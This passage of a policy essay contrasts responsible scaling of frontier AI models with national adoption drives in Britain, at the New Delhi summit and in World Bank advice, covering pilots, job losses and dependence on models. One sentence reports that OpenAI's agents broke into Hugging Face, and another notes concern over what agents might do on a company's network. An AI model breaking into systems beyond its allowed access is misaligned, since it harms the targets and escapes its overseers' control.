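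This is an argument for setting gates by use. An organisation might give the same assistant to every press officer after a short trial and to doctors drafting letters after a longer one, but require separate approval before it orders blood tests. Vought's rules follow this principle. The seven practices apply only to high-impact uses, and agencies are to keep controls proportionate to the risk.

The OECD itself also says gates are only part of the reason tools stall. It says doubts about safety justify some barriers, and it traces others to fragmented data, incompatible computer systems, poor coordination and a loss of trust after earlier failures. Removing the gates would fix none of these problems. Sharing evaluations would help more, particularly for small hospitals, which cannot afford to repeat a large trial but could supplement someone else's with a short local check.

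Badly designed gates trap tools in the pilot phase. If nobody has said what result would be good enough, a pilot can only lead to another pilot. The US exemption adds to the problem, because an agency can put off the full requirements by keeping a tool in its pilot phase for as long as nobody enforces the limits on size and duration. Every pilot therefore needs a pass mark and a date by which the organisation either gives the tool to more people or switches it off.

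## The difference from expanding AI use across an economy

A hospital with rollout gates controls how fast one tool spreads among its own staff, while a government with an adoption policy wants AI use to rise in hospitals, offices and factories across the country. British ministers call this "responsible AI adoption", but a country can pursue it for years without setting any thresholds, because the policy's aims and measures have little to do with the safety of frontier models.

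### Britain's plan to become the fastest adopter

Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the technology secretary's request. He wanted faster economic growth, better public services and a British stake in AI, which might otherwise develop "entirely outside our borders". He cited an estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

Clifford recommended expanding public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning approval and electricity sooner. The government would open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and train tens of thousands more AI professionals. It would also use its purchasing power through an approach called "Scan > Pilot > Scale", in which officials look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly on a small scale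 and roll out the successful ones, nationally if possible.

One of Clifford's examples, a tool for marking the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds, was 92% accurate in a pilot with teachers. He did not say what accuracy would have been too low to justify scaling the tool.

In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, restated the aim as making Britain the fastest AI adopter in the G7. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) announced schemes worth more than £200 million. Firms can apply to a £100 million fund to test AI tools in working conditions, and ministers want to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. By April, workers had taken 1.7 million training courses. That figure may count the same person several times, and it does not measure how well anyone uses AI.

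"Fastest adopter" is a hard target to check. Suppose one country raises the share of firms using AI from 10% to 20% in a year, and another raises it from 40% to 55%. The first has doubled its adoption, while the second has added a larger share of its firms and is still far ahead. Kendall did not say which would count as faster, or when Britain should meet the target. The government reported only that adoption by British businesses was comparable with that in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and of these only Germany is in the G7. It also put Britain among the top 10 to 15 countries for use by individuals.

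The expected benefit is uncertain too. The 2026 response, using OECD estimates, put the gain at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. Clifford's figure was roughly three to seven times as large. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a minister who accepts the higher one will tolerate much more risk to achieve that gain quickly.

Ministers recognise that counting users is not enough, and expect most of the gains to come from "deep adoption", in which a firm redesigns its work around AI instead of using it to draft emails. In the government's research, 71% of firms cited a lack of identified uses as a barrier, and 60% cited limited skills. If a firm with no identified use for AI bought it anyway, the adoption rate would rise but the firm would be no more productive.

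### Adoption as an international aim

The AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February, made the spread of AI an international goal. Its declaration says wide-scale adoption has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". Eighty-seven countries endorsed it, including Russia, Britain, the United States and China, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. However, the United States and China did not join the Paris Call later that year.

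Countries evidently find it easier to agree on spreading AI than on limiting it. They also gave up very little in the New Delhi declaration, which sets up platforms for sharing computing resources, successful uses and safety tools, and describes almost all of these platforms as voluntary. On security, the declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks but sets no limit on any risk.

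Alongside the declaration, AI companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages that developers have neglected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian technology ministry's hope that the usage data would help governments increase the benefits of AI "while mitigating risks".

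The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven participants, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. These seven had promised in Seoul in 2024 to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In New Delhi they promised to collect usage data and run tests, but no result would oblige them to withhold anything. The usage data could still be valuable, because adoption policy badly lacks evidence about what people do with AI and whether it helps them.

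The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, cites surveys of six poorer countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand) in which about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Use by individuals differed much more between richer and poorer countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

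The Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and leave frontier models to others for now. The main aim is to give people access to scarce expertise, such as a diagnosis where there are few doctors. Many of the measures it recommends are basic, such as improving electricity supply, internet access and literacy. By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

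### What has to happen before the next step

Compared with the policies for frontier developers, these adoption plans reverse much of the burden of proof.

| | Responsible scaling of frontier models | National adoption policy |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The capability of the strongest models, and access to them | The number of people, firms and public bodies using AI, and how much they do with it |
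| What counts as success | A stronger model whose residual risk is acceptable | Higher productivity, better services, wider access and a higher place among nations |
| Evidence needed before the next step | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and a case that the safeguards work | A promising use and, for public services, a successful pilot |
| Who must prove what | A developer whose model reaches a threshold must show that its safeguards are adequate | Suppliers and managers must show that a tool is useful. In Britain, regulators would also have to show that they are helping innovation |
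| What triggers a stop | A threshold reached without the safeguards, at least under the original policies | Nothing in the plans themselves, though other laws can stop a particular use |

Clifford called AI an "asymmetric bet" because he thought investing too little was much riskier than doing too much. On that view, anyone who wants to wait has to explain why. He recommended that every regulator publish an annual account of how it had enabled AI-driven growth, including how long its licensing decisions took. A regulator that correctly refused a dangerous product could not report that refusal as enabling growth.

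Clifford's plan does contain a trigger, but it speeds adoption up. If the evidence showed that regulators were not promoting innovation enough, the UK government was to consider more radical changes, such as creating a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products, override sector rules and accept liability for the risks. Clifford also wanted to expand Britain's AI Safety Institute and settle quickly how the country would regulate frontier models. He left that work to other institutions and did not make the pace of adoption depend on their findings.

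The two British papers, the New Delhi declaration and the overview of the World Bank's report set no level of harm at which a country should slow or halt the spread of AI. The nearest thing in Clifford's plan is a procurement process with several gates, in which controls increase with the size of the investment. This protects the budget better than the public, because a cheap program that helps decide benefit claims could do far more harm than an expensive one that schedules road repairs.

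The World Bank comes closer to responsible scaling. It wants governments to use agreed benchmarks when buying AI tools, and to apply existing laws to AI that causes harm. Senegal's data protection commission blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor employees. The Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexually explicit AI-generated content and restored access only once stronger safeguards were in place, which looks very much like responsible scaling. But Philippine officials acted on one product, after the problem had appeared, under laws unrelated to an adoption target.

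No single stopping condition can reasonably cover AI use across a whole economy, because most decisions to stop should be made for each use, at the checkpoints that hospitals and agencies set for their rollouts. A national plan could still name the signs that would make ministers slow their own programme, such as a rise in serious incidents or a sudden fall in hiring. Britain is setting up an AI Economics Institute to track jobs and growth, which could supply some of this data, but ministers have not said what figures would lead them to slow the programme.

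### Hard cases

A model that no frontier policy would cover can still be widely adopted across a country and cause serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed far worse in hospitals than in internal tests by Epic, the hospital software company that supplied it. The hospitals needed a trial on their own patients, because a test for bioweapons or hacking risks would not have revealed the problem.

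Even a weak model can do serious damage, because the damage depends on what people have connected it to. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare a faulty model at a bank, which might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a faulty control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. A rule based only on capability would treat the bank and the utility alike.

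A powerful model that its developer keeps internal, like the unreleased one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, adds almost nothing to a country's adoption rate, because the developer would count as one firm using AI with or without it. All the questions of responsible scaling still apply, including whether the weights could be stolen and what agents might do on the company's network. A ministry responsible for AI adoption would probably not know the model existed, and if it did, it might regard keeping the model internal as a missed opportunity.

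Cheap open-weight models are harder to classify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) summarises a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The report covers American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the companies that use these models, which they choose because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

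The World Bank recommends much the same behaviour that alarms the chairs. It encourages entrepreneurs in developing countries to build on open models, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen, and advises governments to buy from several countries so that they do not depend on one. Officials in Nairobi may see using Chinese models as a way to depend less on America, even if officials in Washington see it as dependence on China.

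The decisive step for responsible scaling came earlier, when the developer published the weights and could no longer recall them. Airbnb's use of a Chinese model does not make the model more capable, but Airbnb does take on the duty to add filters and watch for misuse on its own computers, because nobody else will. A closed model's supplier would perform part of that duty. In return, no supplier or foreign government can switch off Airbnb's model remotely. The chairs' proposal to keep such models out of sensitive infrastructure is sensible where a hidden fault could do great damage, provided officials apply the same test to American models. The case for a ban is much weaker for an app that answers customers' questions.

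Finally, a government could roll out a safe model faster than workers can adjust. Suppose AI removes 100,000 entry-level jobs and retraining schemes can place 15,000 people a year in new jobs. If the losses are spread over ten years, the schemes can keep up. If they happen over two, 70,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second year. The model and the total number of lost jobs are the same in both cases.

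There are early signs that AI is reducing demand for workers in some occupations. The World Bank cites research in China and India that found fewer job postings after generative AI arrived, especially for entry-level workers. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. The Bank also estimates that generative AI could automate only about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries.

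A frontier safety framework would not slow the economy-wide rollout of a model that has no dangerous capability. To help people adjust faster, Britain is putting £20 million into an alliance of employers, unions and young people that will redesign early-career jobs. That may help, but it does not address the pace of adoption.

### The cost of delay

Many supporters of rapid adoption consider speed the responsible choice because people go without help while officials deliberate. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes this argument in the foreword to the bank's report. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. Gill thinks developing countries must not fall behind again by adopting AI late, and that nothing else in prospect offers them as much.

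His best evidence comes from small, well-tested tools. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a full year of learning in eight months, at a cost of about $5 each. If it worked as well for a million pupils, the government would pay about $5 million, and those children would together miss almost a million years of mathematics learning for each year of delay.

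There is little evidence that such results hold up at scale. The World Bank counted 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care on real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those gave causal evidence of an effect on health, quality or efficiency. Some tools did worse than what they replaced. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods. Delaying a tool that works deprives people of its benefits, but a government that rushes a bad tool into every clinic will spend money on it and then have to remove it.

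Faster adoption may not close the gap between rich and poor countries either. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Over ten years, that would make advanced economies about 26% larger than they would otherwise be, and developing economies about 8% larger. Developing countries would still be better off than without AI, which is the comparison that matters most to them, but AI would not help them catch up.

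The argument from delay is also much weaker against slowing frontier development. Rori runs on basic phones and did not need a stronger model than those already available. The Bank itself writes that the benefits to developing countries will depend less on how capable AI becomes than on how widely and well people use it. Clifford expected large benefits from existing models even if progress slowed. A government could therefore spread today's tools as quickly as the evidence supports and still want developers to wait before building much stronger ones.

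British policy partly combines expanding AI use with developing more capable AI. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier. If Britain produced such a champion, the government would be promoting a company whose AI development it might one day have to stop.

Gill separates responsible scaling from expanding AI use too sharply when he advises developing countries to let richer ones worry about whether AI could destroy humanity. A pathogen made with a frontier model's help would cross borders, and poorer countries often have weaker defences against cyberattacks. Because these countries have little say over the models, they have more reason to care how others control them.

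### Choosing what AI is for

In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) argue that European governments have shifted from regulating AI to accelerating it without deciding what they want from it. Powell and Jung, who work at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a progressive British think tank, propose a third approach, "AI directionism", in which governments choose public goals and steer AI towards them.

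They first object that governments judge success mainly by investment and the growth of the AI sector, so a country can do well on both while the public gets very little. Earlier research at the institute found that 85% of AI applications aimed at general improvements to business processes and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. In health, firms concentrated on treatment and paid little attention to prevention. One of the government projects that officials present as signs of AI's promise converts text to British spelling.

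Powell and Jung would place engineers in schools, hospitals and councils to find out what staff need. They would have governments pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of software licences. They would also change tax rules that favour replacing workers. According to the World Bank, a firm in the United States pays less than 5% in tax on automation equipment or software, while the tax on hiring workers for the same tasks has averaged 25% over four decades.

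The criticism of the measures is convincing, but the remedy is less certain. Evidence that the market neglects prevention does not show that officials would choose better projects. Powell and Jung acknowledge that governments' capacity to buy complex new technology based on results is "still highly limited". They could reply that governments already steer AI through tax, planning and procurement, but without a clear purpose.

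Directing adoption would not replace responsible scaling, because a government could choose excellent goals and pursue them with a model whose developer had no adequate safeguards. Powell and Jung call safety essential but insufficient, since people will accept the risks only if they can see what AI is for. They also propose requiring independent experts to audit high-risk AI products, which would bring adoption policy closer to responsible scaling. They present the audits partly as a way to create a new industry, but the audits would also give adoption policy something like a requirement that products must meet before they are used.

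### Institutions as the limit on speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. They reject the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject treating existing professions and rules as fixed. If clinical trials limit how quickly AI can deliver new medicines, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

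They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal, as they think has happened with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

There is good historical evidence that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Factories had to change their layouts before electricity made them much more productive, and computers took years to deliver gains for similar reasons. AI has reached people faster. Lower-income countries waited about 80 years for the steam engine and 20 for computers, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But reorganising a hospital takes years, far longer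 than trying a chatbot, and the World Bank found that most business use is still shallow.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, since a tool can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace them. The rejections are a reason to doubt that a developer can automate everything soon, but they don't justify being less concerned about a company whose progress is already about twice as fast.

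Slow institutions also delay benefits more reliably than they delay harm. A hospital needs training, contracts and new procedures before AI can help its patients, but OpenAI's agents needed none of these to break into Hugging Face. Resilience would help in such cases by making targets harder to breach and quicker to recover. It works best against harms that a society can survive and repair, so it complements limits on the most dangerous models but cannot replace them.

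### Dependence and the power to stop

The more an economy relies on AI, the more disruptive it is to switch a model off. Pendleton and colleagues think that American utilities, transport and communications networks are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they are still fighting. As AI gradually replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to build in protections now, before changes become too difficult and expensive.

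Dependence on a model affects the decision to withdraw it. Suppose officials fear that a model has a flaw that could cause £100 billion in damage, and that withdrawing it for ten days would cost each organisation that relies on it £10,000 a day.

| Organisations that rely on the model | Cost of a ten-day withdrawal | Chance of disaster at which withdrawal is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £100 million | Above 0.1% |
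| 100,000 | £10 billion | Above 10% |

If a model has a hundred times as many users, officials need to believe that disaster is a hundred times as likely before withdrawing it is worthwhile. Tests of frontier models are rarely precise enough to distinguish such probabilities with confidence, so officials would probably leave the model running until something went wrong.

There is still little direct evidence of this effect. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. Withdrawing a model that had run power stations for three years would be much more disruptive.

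Dependence is a much smaller obstacle to pausing the development of new models. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, it kept its existing models on sale, so customers who relied on them could keep using them. Wide adoption is therefore a reason to find dangers before release, while stopping would still cause little disruption.

Governments can reduce dependence by making it easy to change suppliers. The World Bank points to India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, national payment networks shared by many banks and apps, so one provider can leave without bringing down the rest. With a similar arrangement, a hospital or power company could replace one developer's model with another's over a weekend. Switching would not help if every leading model had the same flaw, or if governments ordered all of them offline at once. In either case, the hospital would need staff who can still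 do the work themselves, and adoption rates do not measure whether it has them.
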